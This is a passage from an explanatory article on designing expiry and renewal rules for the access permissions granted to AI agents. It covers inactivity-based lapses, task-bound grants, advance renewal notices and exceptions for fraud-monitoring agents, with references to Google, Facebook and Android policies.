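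Two requests a month are bearable. But if she had 30 connected services under the same rule, she would get one request a day and would probably start approving them without reading. Worse, frequent renewals could push people to work around the controls. Anthropic reports that tiresome requests were driving engineers at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, to bypass permission checks altogether. An owner who is tired of renewing a token might paste a permanent API key into the agent's settings.

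Letting access expire after a period without use avoids most of this, because people don't have to answer questions about access they no longer want. Balash and colleagues suggest it for Google, and note that Facebook adopted a similar policy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a personality quiz collected data from millions of people. Android has also added an automatic check for unused permissions. Among Material Security's customers, a 90-day rule would have cut off about 10,500 apps. Someone who needs a tax app every April would have the minor inconvenience of reconnecting it once a year.

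"Use" is hard to define for AI agents. Balash and colleagues mention ending access if an app hasn't recently contacted Google's systems. But agent A checks Ana's mailbox every few minutes whether or not she reads its summaries, so its access would never lapse under that rule. A thief using a stolen token would also prevent it from lapsing. The assistant service should instead count what Ana does, such as opening a summary or giving an instruction. A yearly limit could cover anything she keeps using out of habit.

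A permission can end when its task ends, if the task has a natural end. If agent B's grant for the conference trip expires when the trip is over, nobody has to renew anything, and the 21 days of leftover access in the earlier example disappear.

The renewal request should show when Ana last used the agent and what it has done since, information that Google's page lacked. It should also arrive about a week before the access ends. Otherwise she may learn of the expiry from a colleague waiting for a reply that agent B could no longer send.

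Some agents are useful because nobody has to think about them. If an agent watches a firm's accounts for fraud, letting its access lapse could cause the loss the agent was meant to prevent. The firm could let such an agent keep its access for a short, fixed period while a second person decides whether to renew it.
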